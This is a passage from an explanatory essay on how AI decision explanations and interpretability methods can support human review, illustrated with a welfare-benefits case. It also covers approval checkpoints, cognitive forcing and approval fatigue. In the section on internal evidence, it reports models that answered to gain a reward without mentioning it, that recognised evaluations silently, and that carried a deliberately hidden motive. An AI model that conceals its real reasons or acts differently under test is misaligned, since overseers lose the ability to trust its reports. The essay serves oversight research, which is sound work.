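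A gap this large in locating errors would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the researchers planted errors in only six problems for each of these two formats, so one or two awkward solutions could have had a large effect. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a plan-first solution classified the error correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for the plain format, which suggests that some of the plan-first solutions were unusually confusing.

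People located only 60% of errors in the direct answers, the simplest format, but 90.5% when the model split the problem into smaller questions. Lim and colleagues conclude that simpler reasoning is easier to verify, but the amount of structure alone doesn't explain this pattern.

### Whether this was a fair test of strategic explanation

The experiment is a poor test of strategic explanation because it left out the faults that an account of strategy is best at revealing. Every planted error was a wrong calculation or a false premise rather than a faulty plan. "Missing reasoning step" was an option for classifying errors, but it was never the right answer. The problems also included all the information needed to solve them, so the model had no outside sources to overlook.

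The format combined a plan with a full written solution, so it wasn't a purely strategic explanation. People had to read both and work out how they were related. Although the format was designed to separate the plan from its execution, only 60% of people identified any point where the reasoning changed direction, compared with 58% with plain reasoning.

The experiment showed no sign that adding a plan helps people find errors of execution. The flowchart that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested on agents' work also had poor results. A fair test of strategic explanation would plant a different kind of error, such as a missing identity check in an otherwise accurate case. It would then compare how often people noticed the error when given a trace, a strategic explanation or both.

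### Plans, classes of decisions and single cases

A strategic explanation is probably most useful for reviewing a whole class of decisions, because a fault in the strategy affects every claim that the system handles in the same way. Suppose the system processes 10,000 claims by searching for names, and a mix-up leads to a wrong proposal in 1% of them. A caseworker who reviewed 50 random claims would have about a 61% chance of seeing none of the 100 mistakes (0.99⁵⁰). Someone who read the strategy once could ask why the system never compares identity numbers. NEOMYCIN's abstract explanations would suit this kind of review because they describe the approach without the details of any one case. The reviewer would still need a sample of logs to confirm that the system follows the strategy.

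When a reviewer has to approve a plan before the system acts, the plan should be specific enough to check afterwards. "Verify the claimant's earnings" is too vague, because a search by name could pass as verification. A better step would be "Compare the identity number on the payroll record with the one on the claim", because the reviewer could then check the log for that comparison.

For a single claim, the strategic explanation works best as a list of what to check next. If the system used the same strategy on every claim, caseworkers would see nearly the same text each time and would soon stop reading it. The agency could instead show only the checks that the system skipped or did in an unusual order on that claim.

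## What a neural network's internal representations can and cannot show

A neural network has no written strategy like NEOMYCIN's, but anyone who runs it can record every number it computes to reach a decision. Researchers have several methods for making these numbers readable. In the benefits case, such a method might reveal that the earlier caseworker's note, "this one looks wrong to me", affected the proposal, although the model's written reasoning mentions only the payroll record.

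### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. Researchers call this list an activation, and the next layer uses it as input.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in their survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so its number often doesn't stand for one thing, such as high earnings. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has numbers, so the features have to overlap. Each feature is then a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list of numbers.

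Suppose an activation has only two numbers but the network represents three features:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Earnings over the limit | (1, 0) |
| Recent house move | (0, 1) |
| Very common name | (0.6, 0.8) |

The first number rises if the claimant has high earnings or a common name, so it has no single meaning. An activation of (0.6, 0.8) may mean that the claimant has a common name, or it may come from 0.6 of the earnings feature plus 0.8 of the house-move feature.

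### Four ways to read an activation

A linear probe looks for one property that researchers choose in advance. They collect activations from cases where they know the answer, such as claims from men and from women, and fit a formula that separates the two groups:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The formula multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. A score above zero might mean "woman" and a score below zero "man".

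A sparse autoencoder finds features that nobody specified in advance. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the general form, which in its simplest version is

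z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are tables of weights, the b's are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by α, and it pushes most of them to zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

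In the example above, both readings reproduce (0.6, 0.8) exactly. The common name alone has a total strength of 1, while the other two features together have 1.4, so training favours the common name. This relies on the assumption that the network works with few features at a time, which the activation alone can't confirm.

An attribution graph links features in one layer to features in later layers and finally to the output. Each link estimates how much a small change in one feature would change another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an example in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had a "Texas" feature on the path to the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention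 confirmed the graph, which had been only a hypothesis until then.

The features in such a graph come from a substitute network, which researchers train to imitate the original using more readable parts. A graph that describes the substitute accurately could therefore describe the original badly. The intervention reduces this worry because the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model.

The newest of the four methods produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapted two copies of the language model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, gets an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If d is the description of h and R(d) is the rebuilt version, training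 minimises the average of

‖h − R(d)‖²

The fraction of variance explained measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. In one paper, autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. When the researchers started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty in later training kept the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries.

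### Information that the network may not use

Suppose the agency trains a probe on the activations from 10,000 applications, and the probe predicts the applicant's sex correctly 95% of the time. A first name is usually enough to tell a person's sex, and the network may represent sex whether or not it affects the decision, so the probe's accuracy alone is not enough to show discrimination.

To find out, the agency's auditors can remove the direction that the probe found. With w scaled to length 1, they replace each activation h with

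h − (w · h)w

and let the network continue from there. Suppose 30 of the 10,000 decisions change, or 0.3%, and removing a random direction changes 20. The applicant's sex then seems to have very little influence through this direction.

A small percentage of changed decisions doesn't completely rule out unfair treatment, so the auditors should look further. If 28 of the 30 changed decisions had gone against women, the network could be treating a small group of women unfairly. The network might also represent sex in other directions, or infer it again from the name in a later layer.

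*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this gap on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and studied an existing probe for truth. They ranked features from a sparse autoencoder twice, once by how closely each matched the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. They then removed different sets of features.

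| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| On both lists | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 |
| Only on the probe's list | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Removing the features found only on the probe's list shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared features. An auditor who judged features' importance by the probe's reading instead of the model's answers would have picked the wrong ones.

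The true gap may be smaller than the one in the table. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12% of answers and the probe's features changed 8.5%.

Changing a feature that tends to be active when a behaviour occurs may not change the behaviour, though researchers often pick out such features and assume that it will. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found this problem in four combinations of model and autoencoder. In one example, a model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

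Guo and colleagues then compared two ways to predict the effect of removing a single feature. A probe predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to a tiny change in the activation, were right in 91–97%. The probe did worse than a coin toss, probably in part because it read only the last position in the text. It therefore predicted no effect from features that were active only at earlier positions.

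A probe finding is a good reason to run an intervention, which can test whether the system uses the information the probe detected. Without that test, the finding is a poor basis for claiming that the system did something wrong. Feature importance scores such as SHAP don't show whether the system uses that information either, because they describe how the output depends on the input.

### Feature dictionaries that differ between runs

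The list of features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network depends partly on chance, so an auditor cannot assume it is simply a list of what the network represents. Training the autoencoder starts from random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that changing only those numbers produced largely different features. In one large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

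In a larger study, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, an old and small model, changing only the random starting point. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, with a close match in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at around 8%.

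The unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, so their instability is less alarming than it sounds. Predictions hardly changed when the researchers removed them, even in numbers four times as large as for the stable features. The unstable features often represented surface details such as capital letters and word fragments. Together, they also covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. In the two-number example, this is like two people choosing different pairs of axes for the same sheet of paper, where neither choice is wrong.

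A feature that has little effect on average could still matter for an individual benefits claim. If an audit of the benefits system depends on a feature labelled "doubtful colleague", the auditors should check that the feature appears again when they retrain the autoencoder.

A good reconstruction doesn't remove the need for this check. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with ones trained on 500 million tokens. On a Gemma model, the reconstruction after 5 million tokens was close to that of the full version, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

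Some methods partly remedy this instability. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable autoencoder from features that recurred across runs, and it reconstructed activations about as well as a normal one. The oldest design, which uses the ‖z‖₁ term above, also had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions were worse.

### Attribution graphs and narrow margins

Many sparse autoencoders keep a fixed number of features and set the rest to zero. A feature just below the cutoff disappears from the graph, although a tiny change could bring it back.

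Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features for the benefits claim. "Payroll record" scores 5.0, "common name" 3.1 and "doubtful colleague" 3.0, so the autoencoder drops "doubtful colleague". An auditor then removes a feature in an earlier layer, which lowers "common name" to 2.9 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

| Feature | Strength before | Strength the graph predicts | Actual strength |
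|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll record | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Common name | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Doubtful colleague | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The graph relies on the same features staying above the cutoff, but "doubtful colleague" overtakes "common name" and replaces it, so a change of 0.2 in one score shifts two strengths by about 3.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that removing one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder kept in 74–89% of cases, across five public pairs of autoencoders for small Pythia models. Li scored predictions of the effect of removing a feature so that 0 is perfect and predicting no change gets 1. (The prediction in the table would get 0.97.) On the pair Li studied most closely, an ordinary attribution graph had a median error of 0.739. The error fell to 0.121 when Li recalculated which features were above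 the cutoff.

However, the corrected graph was worse at predicting what the model would do. Li tested both graphs on whether the model preferred the right verb form, as in "the keys are". The ordinary graph's average error was 0.146. The corrected graph's was 0.285, which was worse than the 0.237 for predicting no change. The features that crossed the cutoff greatly changed the autoencoder's output, but those changes mostly cancelled out inside the real model. A graph can therefore describe the features accurately and still explain the model's decision poorly.

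The cutoff problem mainly affects autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features. On the one pair that kept every positive score, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075. An auditor can also get the exact answer, without relying on predictions, by removing the feature and running the model again. In Li's timings, this was usually faster than calculating the corrected graph. But if a graph of the benefits decision doesn't include the colleague's note, the note may have been just below the cutoff.

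### Labels that misdescribe a feature

A sparse autoencoder outputs numbered features that somebody has to label. A typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so researchers use language models to write the labels and other language models to grade them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has a set of correct labels to compare with the generated ones.

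Researchers built a tool to help experts find bad labels for a neural network's features. Three language models each label every feature, three automatic scores rate the labels, and experts examine and sort selected cases. A label can miss a pattern in spelling or grammar, or the context, such as the topic or tone of the texts. Sometimes the problem is in the features themselves, because a feature responds to nothing coherent or two features split one concept arbitrarily. Three experts tried the tool on 16,384 features. The tool treats agreement between models as a sign that a label is reliable, but the researchers acknowledge that models can share the same bias.

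A missed context could easily hide the error in the benefits case. Suppose a feature is active only on payroll records that the system found by name, without an identity number. A language model given a few of these records might label the feature "payroll record". The label would be true of every example, but it would omit that the system found the records without an identity number, which an auditor needs to know.

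A high score doesn't guarantee that a label is meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, and automatic labels for these features could still score well. Very few of the features reappeared from one run to the next, which distinguished the random network from the trained one.

### Descriptions that identify an activation without explaining it

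A natural language autoencoder needs no separate labels, but its training rewards the verbalizer only for helping the reconstructor find the right activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can do this without explaining anything. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas. Only the first gives any idea of how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but a reconstructor that needed only to find Texas could use either.

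In the benefits case, a description might read "a claim with a doubtful note from a colleague, which is why the payment will stop". The reconstructor could rebuild most of the activation from the words about the note. The words "which is why" claim a cause, but training would reward them only if they happened to improve the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training never requires a description to rule out other accounts of the same activation.

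An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how far the accuracy of an autoencoder's reconstructions can diverge from the truth of its descriptions. The experimenters trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, starting one with ordinary summaries by Claude and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After training, another Claude model judged the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions against the original text.

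| Starting summaries | Variance explained | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstructed activations almost equally well, although 99.3% of the claims from one were implausible. Training made the ordinary version's claims less plausible.

One likely reason is that the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained using only the part of each summary about the last word scored 0.67. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for a version that read 12 activations at once and often quoted the text. It scored about 0.8, but a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, with no description, still scored 0.64. Quoting the text may therefore account for much of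 a high score.

The Qwen experiment used a small model and little data, and larger autoencoders do better. For Claude Opus 4.6, according to the same source, 64% of claims about broad themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. These figures still cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody has a comparable way to grade claims about what the model was doing with the text.

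Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend looking for themes that recur across several tokens and confirming them by other means. They also have some evidence that the descriptions work through their ordinary meaning, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly. Removing true claims also lowered the score more than removing false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims about a text are usually closer to its content, so they would help the reconstructor even if truth itself made no difference. This seems right, so the reconstruction score can't replace an independent check of the descriptions.

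### What internal evidence has uncovered

Independent checks have confirmed several of the suggestions from these descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to investigate odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, including in early versions of the model during training.

| Behaviour | What the descriptions suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Answered an English message in Russian | The model treated the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered | The training data contained translated questions with untranslated answers |
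| Reported 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | The model used an answer it had already worked out | An attribution graph gave the earlier answer more influence than the tool's |
| Gave an even number when asked for an odd one | The model represented that even numbers earned a reward | Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" inside the model produced more odd numbers |

The even-number case is closest to what an agency would want to know. The instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number but never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of the relevant activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's real activation. This made the model give odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

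The result depended on small details of the instructions, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also object to calling the activation a belief, since a simple representation of the instructions would respond in the same way. That objection matters more for philosophy than for an audit, because an auditor mainly needs to know that the reward affected the answer and that the stated reasons omitted it. The intervention supports both conclusions.

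The same method can detect things that a model doesn't write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude represented its situation as a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, such signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The signs also appeared in 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) of ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

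Finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding something. In one evaluation, the descriptions contained fewer signs than the model's own writing, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer. In another experiment, on a model with a deliberately hidden motive, an autoencoder for a layer near the middle revealed the motive, but one for a later layer did not.

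In the benefits case, suppose the descriptions keep mentioning a colleague's doubts. The auditors could then run the hint test in reverse, deleting the colleague's note from the files to see whether the proposals change. This test needs no access to the network's internals, but without the descriptions the auditors might never have thought to run it. Intervening inside the network is more useful for factors that are hard to delete from a file, such as an applicant's sex, which the network could infer from a name, a job title or a medical history.

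### What better methods could and could not fix

Researchers could reduce all of these problems by comparing features across runs, checking them with interventions and training verbalizers on something other than reconstruction. Causes vary in how spread out they are across the network, and some may always be too spread out for a person to follow.

Even with improvements of this kind, an account of what caused a decision will not show whether the decision is right. A complete and accurate account of how the network used the figure of 1,450 would still not show whose earnings the figure represents, which is also missing from the decision trace.

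In one small example, Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features, which changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" for 86 of 800 statements and from "False" to "True" for only 4. The researchers had found features that controlled the answer, but removing them did not raise the model's accuracy above its original 40%.

The causes of a decision matter directly when the law forbids a system from using a particular factor. If an applicant's sex affected the outcome, the agency may have acted unlawfully even if the applicant didn't qualify. A causal explanation can establish that the system used the factor, but whether that use was unlawful depends on the law.

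Activations could also contain a useful warning. If the payroll record included an identity number, the network might have represented that it didn't match the number on the claim, yet still proposed stopping the payment. A probe for such mismatches could then flag the claim for a caseworker to review. But comparing the two numbers directly would be more reliable.

### Specialists with time and caseworkers without it

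All four methods need access to the network's activations. An agency that uses a model through a supplier's interface normally gets only text, so it would have to ask the supplier to run them or to give an outside auditor access.

Interpreting internal representations also takes a lot of computation, human effort and expertise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end processors to train a natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized model, after the initial training on summaries. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Attribution graphs take a lot of human effort for each question. Kim and colleagues designed DECODE for researchers who already know how sparse autoencoders fail.

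A specialist team auditing the benefits system could justify this effort before the agency starts using a new version, after a group of errors that nobody can explain, or when the team has weeks to investigate a single decision that caused serious harm. It would look for influences that affect many claims, and would have time to test each one with an intervention and a random control.

A caseworker who has ten minutes for a claim cannot do any of this. A 500-token description is about 375 words, so the caseworker could read six or seven in that time at a normal speed, from a file with thousands of tokens. Many of the details would be false, and the caseworker could not test the rest.

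Presenting these descriptions as the system's thoughts could make reviewers even more likely to trust them too much. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that people who read this will treat a description as testimony, or as proof of innocence if it mentions nothing suspicious. A caseworker would probably find "the model is confident that this is the claimant's record" more convincing under the heading "What the system was thinking" than in an ordinary justification, though it would be no better as evidence.

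Caseworkers can still benefit from the specialists' audit. If the audit confirms that colleagues' notes affect the proposals, the agency can remove the notes from the system's input. If it shows that the system does not use identity numbers, the agency can display both numbers on the caseworker's screen.

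## Making an explanation a check before the action

Showing both identity numbers helps the claimant only if a caseworker sees them before the payment stops. If the system stops payments overnight and the caseworker reads the explanations the next morning, the caseworker can only find the mistake after it has taken effect. The review must meet five conditions for an explanation to work as a check before the action.

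| Condition | What happens in the benefits case without it | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The action waits for the review | The payment stops on Monday, and the caseworker finds the mix-up on Thursday | Decisions take effect with no recorded approval |
| The explanation contains something that could show the decision is wrong | The screen gives only the earnings and the limit, which would look the same whoever the record belonged to | Wrong proposals come with the same text as right ones |
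| The reviewer can test it independently | The screen has a tick beside "identity confirmed", but the caseworker can't open the payroll file | Reviewers never open a source |
| The reviewer has the time and skill | The caseworker has 30 seconds, or doesn't know that the payroll file can hold two people with one name | Reviews take less time than a competent check would |
| The reviewer may refuse | The caseworker sees the mismatch but has a target for payments stopped | Reviewers almost never reject a proposal |

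Some of these signs come from Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which lists ways to audit human review of automated security work. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate is not reviewing it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that if approvals are a formality, the system is more autonomous in practice than in official policy. An agency can estimate a normal rejection rate. If 5% of proposals are wrong, and caseworkers stop 60% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones, they should reject about 68 in every 1,000. A team that rejects only two or three in every 1,000 is probably approving proposals without checking them.

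The first condition can fail without anyone noticing if nobody answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if it gets no reply. If the benefits system treated three days of silence as consent, a backlog would let actions go ahead unchecked without anyone deciding that they should. The last condition depends on incentives as well as permissions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the reviewer not benefit from the output being approved, which would rule out a manager whose budget depends on stopping payments.

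### Which decisions to hold back

Few agencies can review everything their systems do. Ghanem sorts actions by how much harm a mistake would cause, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly the action has to happen, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. He would require a person's approval for actions that are very harmful or hard to undo, as long as there is time for an informed review. Stopping a payment meets these conditions, because the claimant may miss the rent and a delay of a day or two does the agency little harm. The system could write to the claimant to ask about a payroll record without approval, because that action doesn't meet them.

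Another option is to hold back the proposals that the system is least sure about, but measures of uncertainty can be very unstable. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into 21 topics under eight reasonable configurations, all of which were between 68% and 70% accurate. A rule sending any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers under one configuration and 41.0% under another, partly because the score sometimes came from a point in the output before the final answer. Agreement between configurations was also an unsafe guide, since all eight gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different one.

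In the benefits case, the system would probably report high confidence because its search returned exactly one record. A better trigger than low confidence is a fact about how the system handled the claim, such as a match made by name alone.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated two ways to trigger a review of a case in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. A risk score picks out cases likely to contain an error somewhere. An AI flag points to a particular discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions with error rates high enough to cost them federal money from October 2027. Using both flags and risk scores brought 26 of them below that level, compared with 25 for risk scores alone. Where both methods worked, using risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as using both.

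Much of this advantage comes from the study's assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and fixes a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. The combined method stayed cheaper in most places when he varied these figures, but nobody has yet shown that AI can find SNAP errors this reliably. Flags also can't reveal a job the applicant never mentioned, because the file contains no evidence of it.

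### Approving the plan, each action or the result

The agency also has to decide when the caseworker approves the system's work. A caseworker who approves the plan can catch a missing identity check before the system handles any claims, but not a digit the system later misreads. If the caseworker has to approve every action, the system will prompt them for each search and each file opened, and nearly all of these actions are harmless. If the caseworker approves only the result, they have to review everything at once, after the system has based the rest of its work on any early mistake.

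Early mistakes seem to be common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the typical run, the error occurred 18% of the way through. In a 30-step task, that is around step 5, so a check at the end would leave about 25 steps to redo.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checkpoints where they minimise the expected total time. Each check takes time, but a late one means more work to search through, correct and repeat. They tested the model with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. These results are about speed and preference, so they don't establish that intermediate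 checks catch more errors.

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to carry out an action. This doesn't prove that they review plans better, because they may reject a sound plan after changing their minds, and most individual commands are safe.

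A sensible arrangement for the benefits system is to approve the plan once for the whole class of claims, then hold each claim once, after the system has attached a payroll record and before it stops the payment.

### What to put on the screen

Many approval prompts give the user too little information to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt had shown the user a command instead of its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that script to run.

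*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a plain summary of the action, a sign of how easy it is to undo, the agent's reasons, a way to modify the action, and a note of what happens if nobody answers. This is a good list, but it has no place for evidence against the action. For the benefits case, the screen might read:

> The system proposes to stop this payment from 1 July. Restoring it later would take about three weeks. The payroll record shows 1,450 a month, and the limit is 1,300. The identity number on the claim ends in 417, and the one on the payroll record ends in 902. Nobody has contacted the claimant. The payment will continue until a caseworker decides.

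Only the sentence about identity numbers would be different if the record were the claimant's. The screen should link that sentence to both documents so the caseworker doesn't have to trust the system's copy of the numbers.

### Judging before seeing the proposal

A reviewer who sees the proposal first may look only for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is to make the reviewer reach a judgement before seeing it. This is a type of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to stop and think.

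In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove, and how often they followed the AI's wrong choice.

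| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. The designs did not differ significantly from one another. Ghanem cites this experiment as support for having people judge first, but the results equally support making them wait half a minute.

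Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, and some got no questions. The assumptions group accepted flawed drafts less often than the group asked about changed steps, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. In one adjusted analysis, the assumptions group gave accurate feedback less often than the group without questions, so it is hard to know what to conclude.

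Judging a whole claim first would also mean doing the work from scratch, which removes most of the benefit of the system. And a caseworker who searched the payroll file by name would make the same mistake as the system. It would take less work to answer one question before the proposal appears, such as whether this payroll record and this claim belong to the same person. The caseworker would have to look at the two identity numbers to answer it. Nobody seems to have tested this narrower version.

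### What a check is worth

Whether a check is worth having depends on what it costs and what it prevents. Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, h the catch rate, and L the loss when a wrong decision goes through. Let c be the cost of one review, f the false-alarm rate, and D the cost of needlessly stopping a right decision. On average, the value of the check per decision is

p·h·L − c − (1 − p)·f·D

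The first term is the loss that the check prevents. The other two are the reviewer's time and the loss caused by false alarms.

Suppose that 5% of the benefits system's proposals are wrong, each wrong decision costs 2,000, a review costs 15, and caseworkers needlessly stop 4% of the right proposals at a cost of 100 each. With a catch rate of 60%, the check is worth

0.05 × 0.6 × 2,000 − 15 − 0.95 × 0.04 × 100 = 60 − 15 − 3.8 = 41.2

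With a catch rate of 20%, the first term falls to 20 and the check is worth only 1.2. It breaks even at a catch rate of 18.8%. If the catch rate stays at 60%, the check is worthwhile when more than about 1.6% of proposals are wrong.

The formula also shows how an explanation can save time but make a review less valuable. Suppose a fluent summary halves the cost of a review to 7.5 but lowers the catch rate from 60% to 40%. The value falls from 41.2 to 28.7, but the agency's accounts would show only the saving.

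L is the hardest figure to choose because it has to include the harm to the claimant, which doesn't appear in the agency's budget. It is also an average, so the result is too high if caseworkers catch mostly the less serious mistakes. The review cost is easier to estimate. At the $40 an hour that Chohlas-Wood assumes for SNAP reviewers, $15 pays for about 22 minutes, and a 5-minute check costs $3.33. The formula would need another term for the cost of delay. Delaying a correct proposal to stop a payment means the agency overpays for a few more days, while delaying a correct proposal to grant one makes an eligible person wait longer for money.

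### Approval fatigue

The formula uses a fixed catch rate, but the actual rate can fall as people review more. One cause is approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, and in each session it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

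These figures come from a company that was explaining why it had replaced approval requests with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Even so, the commands were supposed to be obvious, unlike a name match.

Reviewers have limited attention, so they can catch fewer errors when they review more decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model in which every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, though it did not test the model on people. For example, suppose the system in the benefits case makes 1,000 proposals. It matched 100 of them by name alone, and 32 of those are wrong. Of the other 900, 18 are wrong.

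| Policy | Catch rate | Wrong proposals stopped | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000, if caseworkers stay alert | 60% | 30 | 41,200 |
| Review all 1,000, if they tire | 20% | 10 | 1,200 |
| Review only the 100 matched by name | 60% | 19 | about 36,600 |

If reviewing everything tires the caseworkers this much, reviewing only a tenth of the proposals stops almost twice as many mistakes. The agency should still review a few of the other 900 at random, because otherwise it would never find out if the error rate among them rose.

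### How much people review in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other organisations had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and "involved in some way" is a much weaker standard than the five conditions above.

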